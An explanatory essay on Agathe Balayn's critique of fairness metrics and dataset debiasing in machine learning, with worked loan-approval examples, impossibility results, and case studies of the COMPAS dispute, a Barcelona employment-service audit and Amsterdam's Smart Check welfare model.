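# Agathe Balayn's critique of fairness metrics and the computational framing of bias

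## What are fairness metrics and debiasing, and who is Agathe Balayn?

The computer scientist Agathe Balayn argues that fairness metrics and debiasing reduce discrimination to a statistical property of a machine-learning model or its data. She says this hides harms that come from what a system is for, how people act on its results and how companies produce it.

Machine learning models learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. For example, a bank's model estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court's model estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups, or between similar individuals. A protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin, defines the groups. Debiasing means changing a model's data, training or outputs so that it scores better on a chosen metric.

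Balayn began by working on these methods herself. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, her 2018 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) examined the fairness of crowdsourced training data for models that detect toxic sentences. She started a doctorate there in 2019, and from January to August 2021 she also worked as a consultant for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a non-governmental organisation. For EDRi she wrote the policy report *Beyond Debiasing* with Seda Gürses, a colleague at Delft. *Beyond Debiasing* objects to European policy documents that treat debiasing as the main remedy for discrimination by AI, and recommends debiasing only for the narrow applications it suits. EDRi commissioned and reviewed the report but, according to EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, did not adopt it as its own position.

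She defended her thesis in October 2023. During a stay at the software company ServiceNow, she interviewed 72 people along the machine-learning supply chain, and in October 2024 she joined Microsoft Research in New York. Wilking (2026) reported that she moved in September 2026 to RC Trust, a German research centre, where she is starting to study how the people who write AI standards understand supply chains.

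### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are the same for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
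| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Non-repayers approved | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

Whether this model is fair depends on the row one reads.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model fails because it approves 56% of one group and 38% of the other. Some researchers use the ratio of the two rates, here 0.68, and require at least 0.8, following a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Demographic parity is easy to compute because it doesn't take into account who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered that omission a serious flaw. A lender could pass by approving the same percentage of each group,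 even if it chose carefully in one and carelessly in the other. A lender that foresaw every default would fail, because it would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B.

They proposed equalised odds instead. This metric requires the model to approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for non-repayers. The lender's model passes because it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in each group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the approval rates for repayers, on the reasoning that people who would pay back a loan deserve the same chance of getting one.

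Predictive parity instead compares the share of approved applicants in each group who repay, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value. If precision is equal, an approval indicates the same chance of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to. Here it is unequal, since 86% of approved applicants in A repay and only 63% in B.

The fourth definition does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a model should treat similar individuals similarly, a principle now known as individual fairness. Their model M gives each person a probability of each possible result. A second function, d, measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no difference up to 1. The requirement is that

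D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The counts in the table cannot show whether the lender meets this condition, since they contain nothing about individuals. Someone has to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues counted that among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined a public measure, open to dispute and revision, that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set. Individual fairness therefore moves the hard question about equality into the choice of d.

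Other metrics rely on a model of what causes a decision, for instance whether sex affects university admission directly or through the department a candidate chooses. Balayn and Gürses consider these nearly impossible to use in practice because developers seldom know the causal relations the metrics require.

### Why the group metrics conflict

The lender might hope to repair the model until it passes all three group metrics. Arithmetic prevents this in most cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that ties the base rate, precision and the two approval rates together. Write p for the base rate. Out of all applicants, the fraction who are approved non-repayers is (1 − p) times the approval rate of non-repayers, and the fraction who are approved repayers is p times the approval rate of repayers. Dividing the first by the second gives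 (1 − precision) / precision. Rearranged, that is

approval rate of non-repayers = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × approval rate of repayers.

For group A, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8, also 20%. Suppose the lender now requires predictive parity and raises precision in B to the 86% it has in A, while still approving 80% of B's repayers. The middle term for B falls to 1/6 and the result to under 6%, so the model can approve only 4 of the 70 non-repayers in B. A non-repayer in A would then be three and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in B, which violates equalised odds.

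Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when one group repays more often than the other. A group's overall approval rate is the average of the rates for its repayers and non-repayers, weighted by the number of each. If the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, the overall rate must be higher in the group with the larger share of repayers. The two overall rates could match only if the model approved repayers and non-repayers equally often, and its decisions would then carry no information about repayment.

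A developer has to choose among these metrics except in special cases. If the base rates were equal, this model would pass all three. If the model never approved anyone who went on to default, it could satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity even with unequal base rates, but it would still fail demographic parity if it approved any repayers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that return a probability rather than a yes or no. Their first condition was calibration, meaning that in each group, about 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 have the predicted property. The other two were that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the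 base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on a computer making the estimate, so a loan officer who scored applicants by hand would face the same limit.

These results grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica tested for something like equalised odds, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, because a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended,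 against 39% of White defendants. Even if the ratings were equally precise for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders, this difference alone would make the rate of false alarms about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Balayn and Gürses draw the political lesson from the mathematics that whoever picks the metric decides whose idea of fairness prevails. They attribute the conflict between metrics to the errors that models unavoidably make, but leave out the theorems' other condition, that base rates differ between groups. The lesson still holds, because groups often do differ in the data and models do err. Chouldechova would be unlikely to object to it, since she wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

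### Where debiasing acts

Once a developer has settled on a metric, there are three places to intervene: before, during or after training.

Dataset debiasing changes the records a model learns from. Suppose the lender trains its model on past customers who repaid at the same rates as the applicants above. To raise group B's repayment rate in the data from 30% to 60%, a developer could count each B repayer three and a half times. Deleting some records or switching some labels would have a similar effect. Developers hope that a model trained on the altered records will approve the two groups at closer rates. European policy documents have relied heavily on this hope, though how far it is justified is a separate question.

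The second option changes the training rather than the records. Training adjusts a model to reduce some measure of error. The developer can add the chosen fairness metric to that measure, so that an 18-point gap in approvals counts as error, or can set a limit on the gap.

The third is to leave the finished model as it is and change its outputs. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for equalised odds with the smallest loss of accuracy. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, their method needs only the probability of a final approval for each of the four combinations of group and original decision. The lender must know each applicant's group to use the method. For a model that returns a score, the lender instead sets different thresholds for different groups, in some cases with an element of chance.

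Debiasing a model by one metric can make it worse by others, as a crude correction of the outputs shows. To reach demographic parity, the lender could also approve 18 people picked at random from the 62 it turned down in group B, bringing approvals to 56 in each group. Only 6 of those 62 would repay, so the extra loans would go to about 2 people who would repay and 16 who would not. The model would then do worse on the other two metrics. It would approve 43% of non-repayers in B against 20% in A, and the share of approved B applicants who repay would drop from 63% to 46%.

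Developers often choose a debiasing method based on what they can access. Those who control the data may prefer to correct it early, while those who buy a finished model can only adjust its outputs. Fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, are software libraries that provide ready-made metrics and debiasing methods. Balayn later interviewed developers to find out how such toolkits affect their work.

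### Three levels of harm

Every group metric in the loan example uses at most three facts about each applicant: their group, the model's decision, and whether they would repay. Hardt and colleagues called such measures "oblivious" and proved that two situations can produce identical statistics even though they arise in different ways. Most people would judge one of these situations fair and the other unfair.

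Balayn has terms for what those three facts leave out. In their 2021 report, she and Gürses still used "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably, as computer scientists commonly do, but they separated a model's output from the outcome, which is the output's effect on a person. In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) distinguished three levels.

The narrowest is algorithmic unfairness, which is unfairness as the metrics represent it. The gap between 56 and 38 approvals belongs here.

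Distributive unfairness is the unfair allocation of resources in the world that results from a system's recommendations. Fairness metrics are meant to measure it but capture only part of it. They count a loan approval the same way whether it helps the borrower buy a home or pushes them into debt. The loan may also affect relatives and neighbours who don't appear in the data.

Algorithmic harm, the broadest term, covers distributive unfairness and any other harm that a machine-learning system causes or reinforces. Some harms come from the data, as when a lender collects intrusive details about its customers or sorts them into offensive categories. Others come from producing the system, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data or environmental damage from data centres. A system's purpose may also be harmful, even if its outputs are fair.

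The division also appears in her other work. Balayn's doctoral thesis, *On developers’ practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (2023), separates dangers that come from a system's faulty outputs from those that come from its goal or the way it was made. Her example of the first kind is a developer who cleans a dataset for a welfare system by deleting incomplete records. If one population has more gaps in its records, it disappears from the data, the model is wrong about its members more often, and they may lose benefits. A metric that compares error rates could catch this, provided the test data still include them. The thesis also develops diagnostic tools for faulty outputs, so Balayn does not reject technical work as such.

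Comparing error rates would not help with the second kind of danger. A lender could use a model that satisfied equalised odds to find customers for loans on ruinous terms, and every figure in the table would stay the same.

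## What do fairness metrics leave out?

Predatory lending is an extreme case, but in *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses argue that fairness metrics also miss a good deal about systems with respectable purposes. Drawing on many other researchers, they argue that metrics leave out four things: what a decision does to people afterwards, who chose the metric, what the group labels conceal, and what the system is for. Researchers who develop fairness methods have replies to all four criticisms, though some of the replies are much better than others.

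### What happens after the decision

Equal outputs can affect people unequally. Balayn and Gürses give the example of a hiring platform that sends online tests to the same share of disabled and non-disabled job seekers. The platform satisfies demographic parity, but a blind applicant who cannot fill in the test gains nothing by receiving it. Outcomes also depend on how people use the outputs. Judges don't always follow a risk score, so their decisions may be biased when the scores are not, or the reverse. Even when error rates are equal, a mistake can do more harm to some people than to others, because not everyone has the time and means to appeal.

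The loan example shows how parity can do harm. Approving 18 of group B's rejected applicants at random equalised the approval rates but added about 16 defaults. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 50. Before the correction, 24 people in B repay and 14 default, so the average score of the group's 100 applicants rises by 5 points. After the correction, about 26 repay and 30 default, so the average ends up about 2 points lower than before the group applied.

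*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that harm can occur even when the lender picks the most promising of the rejected applicants instead of using a lottery. In its model, a bank sets a credit-score threshold for each group to maximise profit while satisfying a fairness metric, and borrowers' scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default. As the bank lends to more of a disadvantaged group, the group's average gain grows, peaks, and then shrinks until it becomes a loss. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to any of these outcomes. Demographic parity is especially risky when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less profit by lending too much to that group than by cutting lending to the majority. Under equal opportunity, the bank may also give the group fewer loans than it would if it ignored fairness.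 A bank that only pursued profit would never lower the group's average score in this model, provided that the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repaid loan is higher for the bank's profit than for the borrower's score.

Balayn and Gürses cite this result as support, yet it comes from technical work co-written by Moritz Hardt, who had helped to invent the equal opportunity metric two years earlier. Liu and colleagues also suggest a technical remedy, in which the bank directly maximises the group's gain in credit score, subject to a limit on lost profit. To do this, the bank needs a reliable forecast of how a loan will affect a borrower, which is difficult to make. They also found that metrics do harm in fewer situations if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group, so the argument against parity is weakest in that case.

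More recent work points partly the other way. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer lending policy would also benefit the lender. If turning people away costs the lender nothing, and repaying one loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next, then lending to a few more people just below the break-even point later pays for itself. This holds if the policy aims to help the worse-off group. A policy that aims only to close the gap between groups may do so by rejecting more people from the better-off group, and the result then needs further conditions. On American credit-score data, for each policy that gave fairness little weight, there was a fairer one that was at least as good for both the lender and applicants and better for one of them.

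The same model shows that a metric can improve for bad reasons. A lender that cares about accuracy can gain when borrowers default, because it can then reject them with more confidence. If rejection damages people's prospects, a metric that counts wrongly rejected applicants can improve because some of them are no longer creditworthy, so their rejections no longer count as wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues thus derive mathematically the gap between output and outcome that Balayn describes in words.

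### Who picks the metric

A model can rarely satisfy every fairness metric, so someone has to choose among them. Balayn and Gürses object that the developer or owner of the system usually makes this choice, and that the people affected have no procedure for contesting it. They draw on the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who traces the conflict between metrics to two views of the world. Group B might repay less often because of choices its members made or because of unjust conditions. A developer who takes the first view will tend to compare error rates, while one who takes the second will be suspicious of any gap in approvals. If several metrics matter and no model can meet them all, Balayn and Gürses say the provider should revise the requirements or reconsider using the system at all.

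Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that the dilemma is milder than the impossibility theorems suggest. The theorems concern exact equality, but practitioners often accept a small difference. With a tolerance of five percentage points, many combinations of error rates and precision are acceptable for two groups whose base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. The researchers also tested 32 pairings of a prediction task with an attribute such as sex or race, drawn from five real datasets that included Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. In all but three, they could select some number of people so that both error rates and precision nearly matched across groups, with no loss of overall precision.

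The lender's base rates are 30 points apart, but a better model could still keep the two groups within five points of each other on three measures. Suppose it approved 48 repayers and 3 non-repayers in group A, and 24 repayers and 2 non-repayers in group B. Repayers would have an 80% chance of approval in both groups, non-repayers would have a 7.5% chance in group A and a 2.9% chance in group B, and precision would be 94% in group A and 92% in group B.

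But this model approves only 5 non-repayers where the original approved 22, and there is no guarantee that the lender could build it. The experiments of Bell and colleagues have a similar limit. Their program selected people using the true results, which proves that a suitable selection exists but not that anyone can train a model to make it, a problem they leave open. The improved loan model also approves 51 people in A and 26 in B, so it is further from demographic parity than the original. Using the three metrics that Bell and colleagues reconcile means accepting the recorded base rates, and someone who blames unjust conditions for those rates would object to that even with a five-point tolerance.

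The tolerance is also a choice. Bell and colleagues want developers to set it in advance with stakeholders and subject experts, and Balayn and Gürses ask for something similar.

### What group labels conceal

To compare groups, a developer needs a column in the data that assigns each person to one. Balayn and Gürses argue that such columns misrepresent people. Racial categories in existing data reflect only a few aspects of race. A gender column with two values leaves out non-binary people, and it stays fixed even if someone's identity changes. A model can therefore pass a test for gender bias even if the people it treats worst have no category in the data.

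Discrimination on several grounds at once is even harder to detect. Suppose the lender's two groups, A and B, each contain 50 men and 50 women. The lender approves 40 men and no women in A, and 40 women and no men in B. Approval rates are then equal across the two groups and across genders, even though the lender rejected every woman in A. Michael Kearns and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) by checking very large numbers of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

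Balayn and Gürses object that checking metrics across subgroups takes a great deal of computation, and that a provider could choose the subgroups afterwards to make its figures look good. Their deeper objection follows Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) and concerns intersectionality, an idea that scholars developed to show how institutions failed to recognise discrimination against Black women. On this view, a Black woman may face a different kind of discrimination from a Black man or a White woman because of how people and institutions treat her. A table of subgroup rates shows only differences in the amount of discrimination.

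That is a good argument against treating the table as a full description, but a weaker one against drawing it up. Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, whom Balayn and Gürses criticise together with Kearns, offer their measure as statistical evidence and let judges decide which comparison matters. Balayn and Gürses also say group metrics can compare only two groups at a time, but Bell and colleagues compared four racial categories at once, as well as combinations of race and sex. The obstacle they met was that dividing people more finely never narrows the largest difference in base rates and usually widens it, so fewer models can satisfy every metric for every subgroup.

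### Purpose and surroundings

Fairness metrics leave out a system's purpose. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, imagines an algorithmic system that turns elderly people into nutritious slurry, and sets about improving it. Balayn and Gürses cite it to show that a system can count as unbiased if it distributes a bad outcome evenly. They also give real examples, such as police using facial recognition to target a minority. Making the software equally accurate for everyone only helps the police to do this.

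Sometimes a fairness metric measures one part of a system while another part causes the harm. A social network that ranks posts to maximise engagement may push down posts by minorities and promote hate speech or misinformation. Under pressure, the company may treat this as a problem with its content filter and adjust the filter to remove the same proportion of posts from each group of users. The filter then satisfies the metric, but the ranking system keeps promoting the same kind of material. Metrics that compare users can also miss harm to people who don't use the system. A navigation app may give all its drivers similar travel times while sending heavy traffic down streets where other people live.

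In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues traced such failures to abstraction, the habit of analysing a component apart from its setting. They described five traps this creates. Balayn and Gürses take up one of them, the ripple effect, in which a new technology changes the organisation that adopts it, and possibly the organisation's values. A test of the model alone therefore cannot reveal its full effect.

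Technical researchers can answer some of this criticism by widening the boundary of what they measure. The social network could measure how often it shows people posts by minority authors, and the navigation company could count the traffic on residential streets. Someone still has to decide where the boundary goes, and no measurement of this kind would give the inventors of the mulching machine a reason to stop. Defenders of metrics could fairly reply that they never promised it would, but Balayn and Gürses are writing mainly against policymakers who did expect that much.

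### Metrics as a diagnosis

A broader defence is that metrics are useful even when they don't lead to a fair system. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Rediet Abebe and colleagues (2020) accepted much of the criticism of technical work but argued that computing can help people measure a social problem precisely. They argued that it can also require decision-makers to state their goals explicitly, so that others can challenge those goals. The COMPAS dispute supports this defence, since journalists with no access to the company's model used error rates to start a public argument about it. But Balayn and Gürses note that the journalists had to make an informed guess about exactly what COMPAS had been built to predict.

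Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment service, Barcelona Activa, is a harder test of the defence. It examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, draw up a shortlist by hand and send it to the employer. The audit followed this process through seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision, so it covered human choices as well as software.

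Men and women look equal in the overall figures. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Differences between men and women appear when the figures are broken down.

| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
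| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The vacancies matched to women also had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates but under 15% of those shortlisted. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence might reflect exclusion or just how someone had cleaned the data.

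These disparities lie beyond a model's outputs, and Galdón-Clavell presents them as evidence that testing the model alone is not enough. They also support the use of metrics, because the audit found the shortlisting gaps in the table with the same ratio of selection rates that people use to test models, applied at more points and to narrower groups. The other findings came from equally simple comparisons of average minimum salaries, of women's share before and after shortlisting, and of the candidates' ages with those of the city's labour force. But narrow groups can be too small to support firm conclusions. The agency had only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, so the finding that they were shortlisted less than a third as often as men is tentative.

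The audit could not provide a diagnosis in the fuller sense of finding the cause. The data contained no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records lacked gender. The agency did not record its staff's search terms, and the vendor did not disclose how TalentClue ranks people. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the software, the staff and the pool of candidates. The agency also does not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the reassuring hiring figures may be incomplete, and nobody knows how the shortlisted candidates fared later.

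Contesting a system also depends on someone publishing its fairness metrics. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. In a study that Galdón-Clavell cites, only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above the usual benchmark of 0.8. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to post them. This fits Balayn and Gürses's worry about leaving companies to deal with bias better than the hope that metrics will expose those companies.

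Some technical researchers doubt that the standard metrics detect unfairness reliably. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2018) pointed out that a group's error rates depend on both the decision-maker's standard and how risk is distributed within the group. A lender that holds everyone to the same standard will still have different error rates for a group with many near-certain repayers and a group with many borderline cases. Forcing the rates to match can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather treat people with similar risk alike, using the most accurate estimates available.

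Balayn and Gürses cite Corbett-Davies and Goel in support of their critique, but Corbett-Davies and Goel would focus on improving prediction, while Balayn and Gürses ask whether an institution should act on the prediction at all. A single standard of risk also has a drawback, because in Liu and colleagues' model, the profit-seeking bank that uses one turns away people just below the cutoff whom a loan would have helped.

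### Rigour beyond method

Balayn has since extended the argument beyond fairness in a position paper written with nine others (Olteanu, Blodgett et al., 2025). *Rigor in AI* argues that AI researchers equate rigour with the correct use of mathematics and statistics, and so neglect the choices made before and after the calculation. It distinguishes six kinds of rigour, which one can apply to a lender that calls its model fair.

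| Kind of rigour | What it concerns | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Background knowledge and assumptions | Is past repayment a sound guide to who should get a loan? |
| Normative | Values and norms behind the work | Whose idea of fairness does the metric express? |
| Conceptual | Definitions of the things under study | What do "fair" and "group" mean here? |
| Methodological | Choice and use of methods | Does the metric capture that meaning? |
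| Reporting | Which findings appear, and how | Do the overall figures hide gaps between subgroups? |
| Interpretative | Claims drawn from the findings | Do equal error rates show that borrowers are better off? |

Olteanu and colleagues repeat much of the 2021 critique in more general form. They object to treating identity categories as fixed and objective, and they cite the mulching satire in warning that careful statistics cannot justify a baseless or unethical task. Their main example is software that supposedly detects criminality from a photograph of a face. However well its makers test it, they have assumed without good evidence that appearance reveals character.

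Olteanu and colleagues anticipate the objection that such questions belong to ethicists or subject experts. They welcome the experts' help but reply that researchers cannot hand the questions over entirely, because every project already involves choices about which problems matter and what exactly to study. They deliberately set no standard for acceptable answers, so a lender could answer all six questions openly, give answers that Balayn would reject, and go ahead. They do require answers explicit enough for others to dispute, and Abebe and colleagues see much the same virtue in formal methods. They also recommend reporting results separately for different groups, so Balayn's later work keeps the comparison on which group fairness metrics are based.

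## Can correcting the training data prevent discrimination?

European policymakers hoped to stop discrimination before a model produced any outputs. In 2020, the European Commission promised requirements for training datasets that would "prevent negative discriminatory effects early on". Balayn and Gürses found the same hope in other EU documents and objected that a model trained on debiased data may still discriminate.

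### Reweighting the lender's records

The crudest way to debias a dataset is to delete the protected attribute, such as race, so that the model can't use it. This often fails because other columns reveal the same information. Where housing is segregated, for instance, someone's neighbourhood is a good guide to their race. Deleting the column also makes the model harder to check for discrimination, since nobody can compare its results across groups without knowing who belongs to each.

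Reweighting keeps the column and uses it to decide how much each record counts during training. In a standard version, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, the weight of a record is

(share of records from its group × share of records with its result) / share of records with both.

If group and result were unrelated, every weight would be 1. For the lender's 200 past records, 90 of them from customers who repaid, the formula gives these weights:

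| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, defaulted | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, repaid | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| B, defaulted | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

Both groups now have a repayment rate of 45%, but the lender may still approve them at different rates. Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant has savings. In group A, 62 people have savings and 54 of them repaid. In group B, 35 have savings and 21 of them repaid. Across both groups, 77% of savers repaid in the original records, against 15% of everyone else. After reweighting, the figures are 77% and 17%. A model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay will therefore approve the same 62 people in A and 35 in B before and after reweighting.

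With other data, reweighting can narrow the gap considerably. How much the gap narrows depends on which information about people the model receives and where the lender sets the approval threshold, and the developer may decide both after correcting the data.

### Why a corrected dataset guarantees little

Balayn and Gürses criticize EU documents for overlooking biases that arise in the model and its outputs. They give the example of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data, often for a different task. Checking the original data cannot detect a bias that enters at this stage.

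Datasets also go out of date. If the lender opens branches in a new region or an employer closes, next year's applicants may differ from the customers in the lender's records. The weights would then correct an imbalance that no longer exists, or miss a new one.

For images and text, debiasing often means adding examples of the people for whom a model makes the most mistakes. Several companies did this after public audits found race and gender bias in their facial recognition software. But the people missing from a dataset often belong to minorities, so a company that wants representative data has to collect more about them. Balayn and Gürses warn that this could increase the surveillance of vulnerable groups. Developers can instead remove data about the group the model serves best, but this narrows the gap between groups by making the model less accurate for that group.

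Only a few months earlier, Balayn had emphasised the promise of better data. In *Managing bias and unfairness in data for decision support*, Balayn, Lofi and Houben (2021) surveyed computer science research and called uncontrolled bias in training data the root cause of unfair systems. They wrote that most researchers were working on models and outputs instead. They added that developers often discovered unfairness only once a system was in use, and then tried to correct it for the group that had complained most.

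Balayn and colleagues proposed that database software should store fairness requirements and enforce them on the data that developers use to train, test and run a system. A lender's database might, for example, reject a training set in which two groups' repayment rates were too far apart. The researchers defined bias as any systematic difference in labels between classes of people or things. Some of these differences are harmless or even desirable, so people would still have to set the requirements.

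The survey and the EDRi report are compatible, since bad data can cause discrimination even if it is not the only cause. Rules that also apply to live data might detect a change in the population that a one-off correction would miss, but they could not detect the harms described in the EDRi report that do not show up in a database.

Her later work adds that corrections can be hard to maintain. In *Misguided*, an opinion piece, Balayn and Gürses (2024) imagine a postal service that uses a chatbot from Salesforce. Salesforce has adapted a language model from OpenAI, which relies on other companies for computing power and labelled data. Each company updates its part whenever it likes. If Salesforce misses a change to OpenAI's model, the chatbot may begin to fail some groups of customers, even if someone had already corrected that fault. The companies would have to coordinate their corrections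 continually. The largest technology firms are best placed to do this, so a legal demand for fairness might increase their power.

This argument is based on how companies build software, and the opinion piece includes no measurements of fairness corrections failing in this way. But it does identify a problem that better training data cannot solve, because the postal service controls neither the data nor the updates.

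### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried dataset debiasing under more favourable conditions. The city developed its own welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, choosing a type whose predictions are easy to explain. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) put its cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

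Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which applications for benefits need investigation. Investigators can then demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening and send fewer people to investigators, while catching a larger share of faulty applications. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 features, including their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their sex, age or nationality.

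The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked its results, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model did not use nationality, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

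The city then reweighted the training data, much as in the loan example. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave those from non-Western applicants less weight and those from Western applicants more. Among the rest, it did the reverse. Nearly all of the gap disappeared in testing, so the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | By nationality | By sex |
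|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference | City made no correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting the training data had side effects even before the pilot. The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken, an example of the conflict between metrics.

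Lighthouse Reports found that, in the pilot, the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at picking out faulty applications. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024.

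Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training records were cases that warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model had learned from an unusual population. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, but this would better explain why there were too many investigations than why the bias reversed. The measurements are also uncertain, because investigators decided whether a flag was wrong, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. If the investigators' judgement changed, the model could appear to have changed. Chance may also account for part of the gap, since there were so few applications.

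In Amsterdam, a correction that worked in testing did not hold up in use, which is enough to show that correcting the training data does not guarantee a model won't discriminate. The case does not show how often such corrections fail, or whether another year's work would have solved the problem. It also provides no evidence for the 2024 argument about chains of providers, because the city developed the model itself.

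Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even if the reweighting had succeeded. The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their representatives, which called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the first bias results. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, and questioned whether the city should predict people's behaviour at all. He suggested looking instead for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

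### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives data a large role in preventing discrimination. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

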